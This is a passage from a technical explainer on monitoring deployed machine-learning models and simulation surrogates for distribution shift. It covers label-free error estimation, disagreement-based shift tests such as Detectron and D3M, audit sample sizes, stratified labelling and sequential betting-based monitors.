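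A simplified version of a model from Garg and colleagues shows when ATC works. Suppose a classifier adds up two pieces of evidence. The first is reliable, and its strength is drawn uniformly between 0 and 3. The second is a shortcut, such as the background of a photograph, which adds 1 if it points to the right class and subtracts 1 if it points to the wrong one. The classifier is right if the total is positive, and its confidence grows with the total's absolute value.

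The classifier makes a mistake only when the shortcut misleads and the reliable evidence is below 1, which happens in a third of the misleading cases. With a threshold of 0.5, the low-confidence cases are the misleading ones with reliable evidence between 0.5 and 1.5, which are also a third of the misleading cases. The estimated error therefore equals the actual error however often the shortcut misleads. If the shortcut misleads in 50% of cases instead of 30%, both rise from 10% to 16.7%.

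Now suppose the reliable evidence also weakens and ranges only from 0 to 1.2. The classifier gets 83% of the misleading cases wrong, but only 58% of them fall below the threshold. If half of all cases are misleading, the true error is 42%, while ATC's estimate is 29%. The estimate is too low because many of the mistakes are now above the confidence threshold, and ATC counts these as correct.

Methods that estimate a model's error without labels tend to underestimate it. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, tested ATC and similar methods on many shifts in 11 image data sets. For ordinary training methods, the true error exceeded ATC's estimate in 70% of cases, compared with about 50% for an estimate that is too high as often as too low. The methods underestimated the error most when it was large.

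An engineer could adapt ATC to a surrogate by defining a failure as an error above, say, 5% and thresholding the predicted standard deviation. But the Gaussian process in the airfoil study had tiny error estimates for badly wrong predictions, so ATC would have counted those as successes.

*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) compares two ways to estimate error without labels, average confidence and a method that uses the class frequencies from training as a fixed reference. The second method's estimates were mostly within 10 percentage points of the true error rate, and they didn't get worse as the detector's predicted class frequencies moved away from the reference. They could be misleading, though, if the true class frequencies changed. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution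 Shifts* (2026) adds that monitors without any labels typically need many samples and can guarantee a false-alarm rate only by assuming that the model is calibrated.

### Training models to disagree

Disagreement methods look for a second model that fits the old data as well as the deployed one but gives different answers on the new data. If such a model exists, the old data are not enough to determine which answers are right.

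Detectron, the method of Ginsberg and colleagues, turns this into a test for classifiers:

1. Take a batch of m new inputs and the deployed model's answers to them.
2. Train a second model of the same type to give the correct labels on the old training data and any answer except the deployed model's on the new inputs.
3. Remove the new inputs on which the two models now disagree, and train another model on the rest. Use at most five models in total.
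4. Calculate the share of the m inputs on which at least one of these models disagreed.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 about 100 times with batches of m held-out old inputs, and raise an alarm if the share for the new batch is above the 95th percentile of these results.

With m new inputs, each new input has a weight of 1/(m + 1) in training, and each old one has a weight of 1. If there are 50 new inputs, disagreeing on all of them has a total weight of 50/51, slightly less than getting one old case right. This keeps the second model accurate on the old data. Training also stops early if accuracy on held-out old data drops by more than 5%.

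Step 5 is necessary because a flexible model can learn to disagree on almost any small batch if it trains for long enough. The engineer therefore needs to check whether the model learns to disagree more easily on new inputs than on old ones. The calibration requires only old data, so the engineer can run it before using the model.

A variant measures the entropy of the models' combined probabilities (how evenly they are spread over the classes) instead of counting disagreements. Ginsberg and colleagues tested both versions on three shifts known to reduce accuracy. The new data were a re-collected version of CIFAR-10's test pictures, tissue slides from another hospital (Camelyon17) and heart patients from other health systems. The table gives the share of batches in which each method detected the shift at a 5% false-alarm rate, first for batches of 10 inputs and then for batches of 50.

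| Method | CIFAR-10.1 | Tissue slides | Heart patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel test | 24%, 5% | 42%, 69% | 9%, 27% |
| Classifier test | 3%, 4% | 11%, 59% | 15%, 98% |
| Disagreement in an ordinary ensemble | 23%, 74% | 10%, 13% | 2%, 32% |
| Detectron, disagreement | 37%, 83% | 97%, 96% | 24%, 82% |
| Detectron, entropy | 35%, 92% | 97%, 100% | 45%, 100% |

Detectron did best overall, particularly with ten inputs. Earlier tests of the kernel method had used at least 200 inputs, so small batches put it at a disadvantage.

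All three shifts were harmful, so these results do not show how often Detectron would raise an alarm for a harmless one. The 5% rate applies only to batches from the old distribution.

The method can also help choose which cases to check. On CIFAR-10 and its re-collected version, accuracy was higher on the inputs that no model had disagreed on, and that accuracy rose as the number of models grew. The inputs that the first models disagreed on were therefore more likely to be misclassified.

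Detectron doesn't yet work for surrogates that predict numbers. Ginsberg and colleagues suggest training the second model to differ from the first as much as possible, for instance in squared error, but leave this for future work. They also warn that the test can miss harmful shifts if too many different models fit the old data, because a second model can then easily disagree with the first on held-out old inputs too.

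### Monitoring without the training data

Detectron has to train new models for every batch, and it needs the original training data to do so. A hospital may not be allowed to keep patient records for this purpose. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, which avoids both requirements.

D3M gives the network a last layer that outputs a probability distribution over the class scores instead of fixed scores. For each batch of inputs, it draws many sets of predictions from this distribution, compares each set with the network's average prediction, and records the highest disagreement rate. Before deployment, it does this for many batches of held-out old data and stores the rates. After deployment, it needs only the network and these stored rates, and it raises an alarm if the rate for a new batch is above a high percentile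 of the stored ones.

Nguyen and colleagues prove guarantees for an idealised version with two classes, assuming that the correct labelling rule stays the same. This version searches all models that are accurate enough on the old data for the one that disagrees most with the deployed model. The highest possible disagreement rate is a on the old data and b on the new data.

- For a shift that doesn't make any of these models disagree more, the false-alarm rate is at most slightly above the chosen level.
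- If b is greater than a, the method detects the shift with high probability, given enough new inputs. Halving the gap b − a roughly quadruples the number it needs.
- If b is no greater than a, the detection rate can't exceed a fixed multiple of the false-alarm rate, however many new inputs arrive. This can happen even when the shift is harmful. It is more likely if the deployed model was inaccurate to begin with, because other models can then disagree with it a lot on the old data.

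These guarantees concern disagreement between models, not error. The deployed model may be right about the new data while another model that fits the old data is wrong. The two then disagree, and the paper counts the shift as harmful. The paper does state that disagreement would imply higher error if the disagreement rate rose by at least twice the total variation distance between old and new inputs. But this condition can never hold after a shift because, by the definition of that distance, no rate of this kind can change by more than the distance itself. An alarm from D3M therefore means that the old data do not determine the answers on the new data, and the deployed model's answers could still be right.

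In practice, D3M samples from the last layer instead of searching all models. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that most samples agree with the average prediction, so they make the samples more varied by flattening the class probabilities and drawing answers at random from them.

With batches of 10 inputs, D3M detected the shift in 40% of batches for CIFAR-10.1, 89% for the tissue slides and 38% for the heart patients. With batches of 50, the rates were 74%, 99% and 69%. The heart-patient results varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points at 50 inputs. The paper's comparison with Detectron gives D3M an advantage, because D3M ran at a false-alarm level of 10%, while the paper's figures for the other methods match those that Ginsberg and colleagues measured at 5%.

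The paper also includes a harmless shift, which the Detectron experiments lacked. A model trained on hospital records from before 2018 predicted which patients would die within 14 days. Its performance hardly changed in later years, and D3M raised few alarms compared with the other methods. When the team trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added other age groups to the test data, performance clearly fell, and all the methods detected the change.

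### An error bound from disagreement

Rosenfeld and Garg use disagreement to calculate an upper bound on a classifier's error. They start from an identity:

new error = old error + (new error − old error)

An error is a disagreement with the correct labels, so the part in brackets is the increase in how often the classifier disagrees with them. Nobody knows this increase without labels. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore train another classifier, the critic, to agree with the deployed one on old data and disagree with it on new data, and use the critic in place of the correct labels. With n_old held-out old cases, n_new new ones and a failure probability of δ, the bound is

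new error ≤ old error + (critic's disagreement on new data − on old data) + √( (n_old + 4n_new) · ln(1/δ) / (2 · n_old · n_new) )

Suppose the classifier is wrong about 10% of old cases, and the critic disagrees with it on 4% of old cases and 24% of new ones. The first two terms then add up to 30%. With δ = 1%, the last term adds 3.4 percentage points if there are 10,000 cases of each kind, and 10.7 points if there are 1,000 of each. Some of the shifts in the paper's tests had only 68 new cases, so the last term adds at least 18 points.

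The bound assumes that the critic's disagreement with the model increases at least as much as the correct labels' would. In the example of the two worlds, the critic must find a labelling at least as bad for the model as the true one. Rosenfeld and Garg only consider critics that are linear in the network's features or in its class scores. They argue that the true labelling is unlikely to be worse for the model than every simple alternative that fits the old data. As they note, the assumption is equivalent to the bound itself, apart from sampling error, so only labels can confirm it for a particular shift.

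For ordinary training methods, the bound held for all shifts when the critic used the full features and for 98.9% when it used the class scores. It was much looser than an estimate like ATC, differing from the true error by an average of 28 percentage points with features and 15 with class scores, compared with 7 for ATC. Leaving out the sampling term reduced the difference to 8 points, but the result then held for only 76% of shifts.

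The bound with class scores held for only 75% of shifts when the encoder had been trained to make old and new features indistinguishable, which engineers sometimes do to help a model adapt to new data. A critic that agrees with the model on old data and disagrees with it on new data would tell the two apart, so no such critic can exist if the features hide the difference. The correct labels can still differ, so the bound can fail. The same could happen if feature collapse hides the shift.

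Training may also fail to find the best critic. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) shows that minimizing the loss functions used to train the critic does not always maximize disagreement, even with unlimited data. The error bound can then be too low.

### Comparing unlike predictors

The engineer can also look for disagreement among existing predictors, such as a Delaunay interpolant, a neural network and an ensemble. This takes less computation than training new predictors to disagree, and the existing ones can still disagree outside the training data because their functions have different shapes. In the earlier example of x² with training inputs between −3 and 3, a ReLU network predicts about 27 at x = 6. A surrogate that copies the nearest training output predicts 9, and a Gaussian process that has returned to the average training output predicts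 about 3.

Such a difference gives a lower bound on the larger of the two errors, without any assumption about the shift. By the triangle inequality, if two predictions differ by 24, at least one of them is wrong by 12 or more. But the difference gives no upper bound. The true value here is 36, so the three errors are 9, 27 and 33, and the largest error exceeds the largest difference of 24. Even if all the predictors agree, they may all be wrong by the same amount.

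Networks of the same kind often agree for this reason, which may be why the ordinary ensemble rarely detected the shift in the tissue slides. That result doesn't show how well predictors of different kinds would do. To set an alarm threshold for them, the engineer can follow Detectron's method, which is to calculate the average disagreement on each of many held-out batches and take the 95th percentile of those averages.

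Agreement is even weaker evidence when all the predictors use the same encoder, because they can all start from the same wrong code. In the earlier example, the encoder kept an airfoil's thickness t but not the bend s of its tail. Predictors that received both could disagree about the new airfoil, which has t = 0.5 and s = 0.2. The rules t, t + s and t + 5s all fit the training airfoils perfectly because those have straight tails (s = 0), but for the new airfoil they predict 0.5, 0.7 and 1.5. At least one predictor should therefore use a separate encoder or direct measurements of the shape.

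## Checking the bound with a small number of labels

Without labels, an engineer can judge whether a surrogate is right about Estatebacks only by assuming something about how the outcomes can change. A more direct check is to pick a few dozen new Estatebacks at random, simulate each one to get its true value, and count how many of the surrogate's errors exceed the stated bound. In other fields, getting a label may require a repeated measurement or an expert's opinion.

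### Counting violations

If the violation rate is p, the chance of seeing no violation in n random cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 5% and n = 59, this is 0.0485, so a bound that fails in 5% or more of cases has less than a 5% chance of showing no violation. If the engineer checks 59 random cases and sees no violation, the rate is below 5% with 95% confidence.

*Pass-Fail Testing* (Gilliam, Leigh and colleagues, 2009) gives the general formula. To show with confidence C that the rate is below p, the engineer needs at least ln(1 − C)/ln(1 − p) cases. With a 5% limit, raising the confidence from 95% to 99% increases the number of cases from 59 to 90. Lowering the limit to 1% has a larger effect, requiring 299 cases at 95% confidence.

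The table shows how many random cases the engineer needs, at 95% confidence, if some of them turn out to be violations. The numbers come from *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods* (Hallee and Metzroth, 2017), which uses the same calculation to work out how many times to run a code for nuclear safety analyses.

| Violations found | Cases needed for a 5% limit | Cases needed for a 1% limit |
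|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |
| 3 | 153 | 773 |
| 4 | 181 | 913 |

With only 59 cases, one violation raises the limit from 5% to 7.8%, and two raise it to 10.3%.

The smallest test also rejects many good bounds. A bound with a true violation rate of 2% has only a 30% chance of passing with 59 cases and no violations allowed. Its chance of passing rises to 70% with 181 cases and up to four violations allowed.

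The engineer has to choose the number of cases in advance. Suppose the engineer finds one violation in 59 cases and then labels 34 more to try the 93-case test. Under this procedure, a bound with a violation rate of exactly 5% has a 7.5% chance of passing one of the two tests, so the confidence falls below 95%.

Gilliam and colleagues stress that the calculation assumes independent trials and a constant rate. Testing fifty-nine slight variations on one Estateback provides little more evidence than a single test. The result is also an average, so the bound can still fail on every car of a rare body style.

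One correctly labeled violation is enough to refute the assumptions behind a worst-case bound, but 59 cases without a violation don't prove them.

### What to record

The engineer should record the error, the bound, and the ratio of error to bound for every case. A ratio above 1 is a violation. Two audits of 59 cases can both have no violations, but if the largest ratio is 0.3 in the first and 0.98 in the second, the bound in the second audit has almost no margin left.

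Averages can hide individual failures. In the airfoil study, a bound averaged 95 times the error but still failed often. Plotting the ratios against the size of the bound would have shown that it failed where it was close to zero. Plotting them against distance to the training data, each input variable and time can reveal other patterns. Recording the sign of each error is also useful, because errors that all have the same sign suggest a bias.

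*Estimating Instrument Performance* (Lu, 2020) explains that measured values can give a more precise estimate than pass-or-fail results, even with fewer tests, if a standard distribution fits them well. Suppose the natural logarithms of 20 ratios look normally distributed, with a mean of −1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.6. A ratio of 1 has a logarithm of zero, which is 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. According to standard tables, a distance of about 2.4 standard deviations is enough with 20 labels to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of ratios exceed 1. Counting violations, even if there were none among the 20, would only show that the violation rate is below 14%.

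This shortcut works only if the largest ratios follow the same curve as the rest. The ratios for the airfoils that the encoder placed among the wrong shapes might not have followed it, and a sample of 20 can easily miss a small group like that.

### Flagged and unflagged cases

Engineers naturally simulate the cases flagged as suspicious, but labels for those cases can't reveal silent failures, which are by definition unflagged.

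Suppose a surrogate has predicted the drag of 10,000 new shapes and the warning system has flagged 1,000 of them. The engineer labels 50 flagged shapes and 100 unflagged ones, chosen at random within each group.

| Group | Shapes | Labels | Violations found | Violation rate | Estimated violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 50 | 20 | 40% | 400 |
| Unflagged | 9,000 | 100 | 3 | 3% | 270 |
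| All | 10,000 | 150 | 23 | 6.7% | 670 |

If the engineer had labelled only flagged shapes, the second row would be empty, and the first row would look the same whether there were no silent failures or 9,000. With both rows, the engineer learns that about 40% of the violations are silent. Three violations in 100 cases are weak evidence, so at 95% confidence the rate among unflagged shapes could be as high as 7.6%, or about 680 silent failures.

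Weighting each group's violation rate by its share of all shapes gives an overall estimate of 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 3% = 6.7%. Dividing the 23 violations by the 150 labels would give 15%, which is too high because a third of the labels went to the tenth of shapes with the 40% rate.

Survey statisticians get the same answer by weighting each labeled case by one divided by its chance of selection, a method that *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) applies to machine learning. Here, each flagged label represents 20 shapes and each unflagged label represents 90, so the 20 flagged and 3 unflagged violations give 20 × 20 + 3 × 90 = 670 violations.

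*Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (2016) gives the variance of such an estimate as the sum of W²p(1 − p)/n over the groups, where W is a group's share of all cases, p is its violation rate and n is its number of labels. In the example, the standard error is 1.7 percentage points, compared with 2.0 for 150 labels spread at random over all the shapes.

The best split gives each group labels in proportion to W√(p(1 − p)). In the example, about 114 of the 150 labels should go to unflagged shapes, even though flagged shapes fail 13 times as often. *Near Optimal Stratified Sampling* (2019) addresses the problem that the variances p(1 − p) are unknown before labelling begins.

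Weighting cannot correct for cases that had no chance of selection. *Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review* (2026) therefore has experts review a random fraction of the cells when labelling cell types. Its guarantee for the unreviewed cells requires the chance of review to stay above a fixed minimum.

When software sorts documents for a lawsuit, lawyers use the term "elusion" for the share of unreviewed documents that are relevant. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" in the field on samples of 2,399 documents, which give a margin of error of 2 percentage points. That sample size assumes a rate of 50%, which requires the largest sample. For a rate near 3%, about 280 documents give the same margin.

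### Monitoring over time

A bound that passes its audit in January can fail in June. Monthly audits would catch this, but the chance of at least one false alarm grows with each audit, as it does with weekly tests on the inputs.

Adding new data to the old and testing again also makes false alarms more likely. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated 1,000 sequences of coin tosses and recalculated an ordinary 90% confidence limit as the tosses came in. At any given moment the limit was wrong in about 10% of the sequences, but the share in which it had been wrong at least once soon rose well above 10%. Dividing the permitted 10% error rate among all the checks restores the guarantee, but this ignores how similar successive checks are, which makes the test slow to detect real problems.

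In testing by betting, an auditor starts with 1 unit of play money and bets on each case that it will violate the bound. Suppose each violation multiplies the money by 2.9, and each case in which the bound holds multiplies it by 0.9. If the violation rate is 5%, the average factor is 0.05 × 2.9 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 1, so the auditor can't expect to gain. A 1939 theorem by Ville implies that the chance of the money ever reaching 20 units is then at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore check after every case, stop at any time, and raise an alarm at 20 units, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole life of the system.

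If the true violation rate is 20%, the money reaches 20 units after roughly 23 cases. If the rate is 10%, it takes about 260 cases, or about 145 with a bet half as large. Practical methods therefore adjust the bet as they go, using only past results, or split the money among several bets.

A long run without violations delays the alarm if the bound later fails. After 59 cases without a violation, the auditor has only 0.002 units left and would need nine violations in a row to reach 20. To detect a sudden change sooner, the auditor can start a new bet at every case. False alarms will then happen eventually, but the method guarantees a minimum average time before the first one.

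**Tracking the violation rate.** The method of Podkopaev and Ramdas compares two limits:

1. Calculate an upper confidence limit U for the violation rate on held-out old data.
2. Choose a tolerance ε, the increase that is still acceptable.
3. After each new label, or batch of labels, update a lower confidence limit L for the violation rate since deployment. L must be valid at all times at once, which betting or a related technique can ensure.
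4. Raise an alarm when L is above U + ε.

If U is 7% and ε is 5 percentage points, the method raises an alarm once we can conclude, at the chosen confidence level, that the new violation rate is above 12%. It works for any error measure with known limits, does not assume a particular kind of shift, and does not raise an alarm for harmless shifts.

Podkopaev and Ramdas tested it on a classifier of handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. Of the distortions they applied, only shifting the digits sideways or up and down was consistently harmful, although it looks like the mildest to a person. They also monitored the coverage of prediction sets on CIFAR-10 photographs with three levels of artificial fog. The target was 90% coverage with a tolerance of 5 points, and only the thickest fog consistently reduced coverage by more than that.

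When the distribution keeps changing, the method tracks the average violation rate since deployment, which responds slowly. If the rate is 5% for 1,000 cases and then jumps to 25%, the average takes another 333 cases to reach 10%.

**Weighted conformal martingales.** A martingale is a quantity, such as the auditor's money, whose expected next value equals its current one. In a conformal test martingale, the auditor bets on the rank of each new error instead of on violations. The auditor converts each rank to a p-value, which is the share of calibration errors, counting the new error itself, that are at least as large as the new error. If nothing has changed, all p-values between 0 and 1 are equally likely. A bet on small p-values might multiply the money by 1.48 when p = 0.02 and by 0.6 when p = 0.9.

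Such a test also reacts to harmless shifts. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with medical spending data in which the standard martingale raised an alarm even though the shift had raised coverage above its target. The paper's method weights the calibration cases by the estimated density ratio, as weighted conformal prediction does. In the same example, the weighted version narrowed the intervals and raised no alarm. It does raise an alarm if the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, or if the inputs have moved so far that the weights no longer correct for the shift.

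In tests with concept shift, Prinster and colleagues measured how many cases passed between the change and the alarm at a lifetime false-alarm rate of 1%.

| Data | WATCH | Podkopaev and Ramdas |
|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 |

WATCH probably gains some of this speed by using the rank of every error, while the older method used only whether each interval missed. But unusually small errors can also trigger WATCH, so its alarm means that the errors have changed, not necessarily that violations have become more common. When both methods were run in versions that keep restarting, WATCH was much faster only on the superconductor data (143 cases against 193).

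Like the average violation rate, both methods can miss a group of inputs where the intervals fail if fewer violations on other inputs offset those failures. *Bet on Features* (2026) addresses this by letting the bets depend on the inputs, so the auditor can, for example, bet more on violations among cars with steep rear windows.

**Adding approximate labels.** *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* combines a few true labels with many synthetic ones from another model. An engineer could use a coarse, fast simulation for the synthetic labels. Suppose the coarse simulation finds violations in 4% of a large set of unlabelled cars. On 100 other cars, it finds five violations and the full simulation finds seven. The corrected estimate is 4% + 7% − 5% = 6%. This estimate is right on average however inaccurate the coarse simulation is, but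 it is only precise if the two simulations usually agree.

Adding synthetic labels to the true ones sped up detection only modestly. In an image test with one true label and 15 synthetic labels per step, the error rate crossed the permitted level at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, and the method using only true labels did so at about step 800. A method without true labels raised no alarm during the test. The permitted false-alarm rate was 25%, and a lower one would have delayed detection.

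The monitor can also adjust which cases are selected for labeling as results come in. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) varies each case's chance of human review, and its confidence limits remain valid whenever the user stops collecting labels.

### Late, noisy and missing labels

Some labels arrive late. The hospital model of Nguyen and colleagues predicts deaths within 14 days, so it takes two weeks to confirm that a patient survived that period. Podkopaev and Ramdas allow for labels that arrive in delayed batches, but no test can raise an alarm about outcomes that haven't arrived. If a company makes 50 predictions a day and labels take a month, it makes about 1,500 predictions before the first label arrives.

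The labels that arrive first may also be unrepresentative. A hospital learns of deaths before it can confirm survivals, and a simulation of smooth airflow usually finishes sooner than one of separated flow. The engineer should therefore wait for the whole batch. If some simulations never finish, counting them as violations gives a safe upper limit on the violation rate.

Noisy labels make the count of violations uncertain. If a measurement can be off by up to 0.1, the engineer can be sure of a violation only when the measured error exceeds the bound by more than 0.1, and sure that the bound held only when the measured error is at least 0.1 below it.

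When experts assign classes, their mistakes can make correct predictions look like violations. If 2% of the expert labels are wrong, even a perfect model has only a 0.2% chance of passing the 299-case test for a 1% limit. A second expert can recheck the apparent violations, but should also recheck some of the apparent successes, because a wrong label can also hide an error. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) uses a statistical model to send experts the labels whose correction is likely to affect the final score most.

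The hardest problem arises when labels exist only for accepted cases. A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that if people always reject a certain kind of case, nobody can assess a model's accuracy on it. Suppose a bank accepts 600 of 1,000 applicants and finds a violation rate of 3% among them. The rate for all applicants could be anything from 1.8% to 41.8%, because the outcomes for the other 400 are unknown.

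Some records hide the gap because they count untested people as negative, as in the data that *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) considers. A model that predicts "healthy" for an untested patient then seems to be right even if the patient is sick.

An engineering company creates selective labels if it builds prototypes only of the cars with the lowest predicted drag. The surrogate is more likely to have underestimated the drag of these cars, so the violation rate among the prototypes may be higher than the rate among all designs. The company can correct for this by testing a few randomly chosen rejected designs and weighting them to account for their chance of selection.

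Random acceptance isn't always ethical. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies predictions of neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine which patients' recovery outcomes are observed. For the other patients, it relies on experts' judgements of what would have happened. Those judgements can be wrong, so the paper evaluates the two groups separately.

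### After a failed audit

The right repair depends on why the bound failed. A few more simulations can separate the main causes.

| Suspected cause | Check | Result that confirms it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept shift | Label some old training inputs again | The true values have changed | Withdraw the surrogate, relabel the data and retrain |
| Wrong encoder | Simulate the shape that the decoder draws from the code | The prediction fits this shape but not the original | Retrain the encoder on more varied shapes |
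| Wrong constant | Simulate pairs of similar inputs near the violation | The slope between them is greater than L | Raise the constant or add training data there |

Relabeling some of the old inputs is a sensible first check. The surrogate was trained on them, so neither distance from the training data nor an unfamiliar shape can explain a change in their true values. If the new drag values for ten Fastbacks match the old ones, the relation between inputs and drag probably hasn't changed for Fastbacks.

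The encoder check follows from splitting the total error into encoder error and interpolation error. In the earlier example of the bent tail, the decoder would draw the airfoil with a straight tail, and a simulation of that shape would give the predicted value of 0.5. The prediction is therefore correct for the straight-tailed airfoil rather than the bent-tailed one that was the actual input.

Like the training data, the simulated pairs can prove that L is too small but not that it is large enough. To check γ for the Delaunay bound, the engineer needs at least three points in a line instead of a pair.

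WATCH diagnoses the cause of an alarm without extra simulations by running a second martingale on the inputs alone. Prinster and colleagues attribute the alarm to concept shift if only the main martingale raises it, and to extreme covariate shift if both do. But inputs and outcomes can change together, and relabelling old inputs can then reveal a concept shift that this rule would miss.

**Widening the bound.** The recorded ratios show how much wider the bound has to be. With 95% confidence, the largest ratio in 59 random cases is at least as large as 95% of all ratios. If it is 1.8, we can be 95% confident that multiplying every bound by 1.8 lowers the violation rate to 5% or less. The 19 cases that conformal prediction needs are too few for this, because the largest of 19 ratios is that high in only about 62% of samples.

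More labels allow a tighter correction. With 153 cases, the engineer can use the fourth-largest ratio instead. Hallee and Metzroth found that, for normally distributed values, the largest of 59 was on average 41% above the level it was meant to estimate, while the fourth-largest of 153 was 21% above. They recommend 153 runs for this reason.

Multiplying barely increases bounds close to zero, like those in the airfoil study. For these bounds, the engineer can instead calculate how much each error exceeds its bound and add the largest excess in 59 cases to every bound. Both corrections apply only to cases like those in the sample.

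If the wider bound is too loose to be useful, the engineer has to retrain the surrogate or withdraw it. The audited cases make good training data because they come from the region where the surrogate failed. But once the engineer has trained on them, they can't be used to test the new surrogate, so testing it requires a fresh random sample.

Until it passes, the engineer can run the full simulation for the affected group and keep using the surrogate for the rest. If the audit suggested the group, for instance because all four violations had steep rear windows, the pattern may be due to chance, so a new sample of the remaining cars has to confirm that the bound holds for them. If the engineer can't describe the affected group or obtain enough labels, the safe choice is to withdraw the bound and simulate every car whose drag matters.
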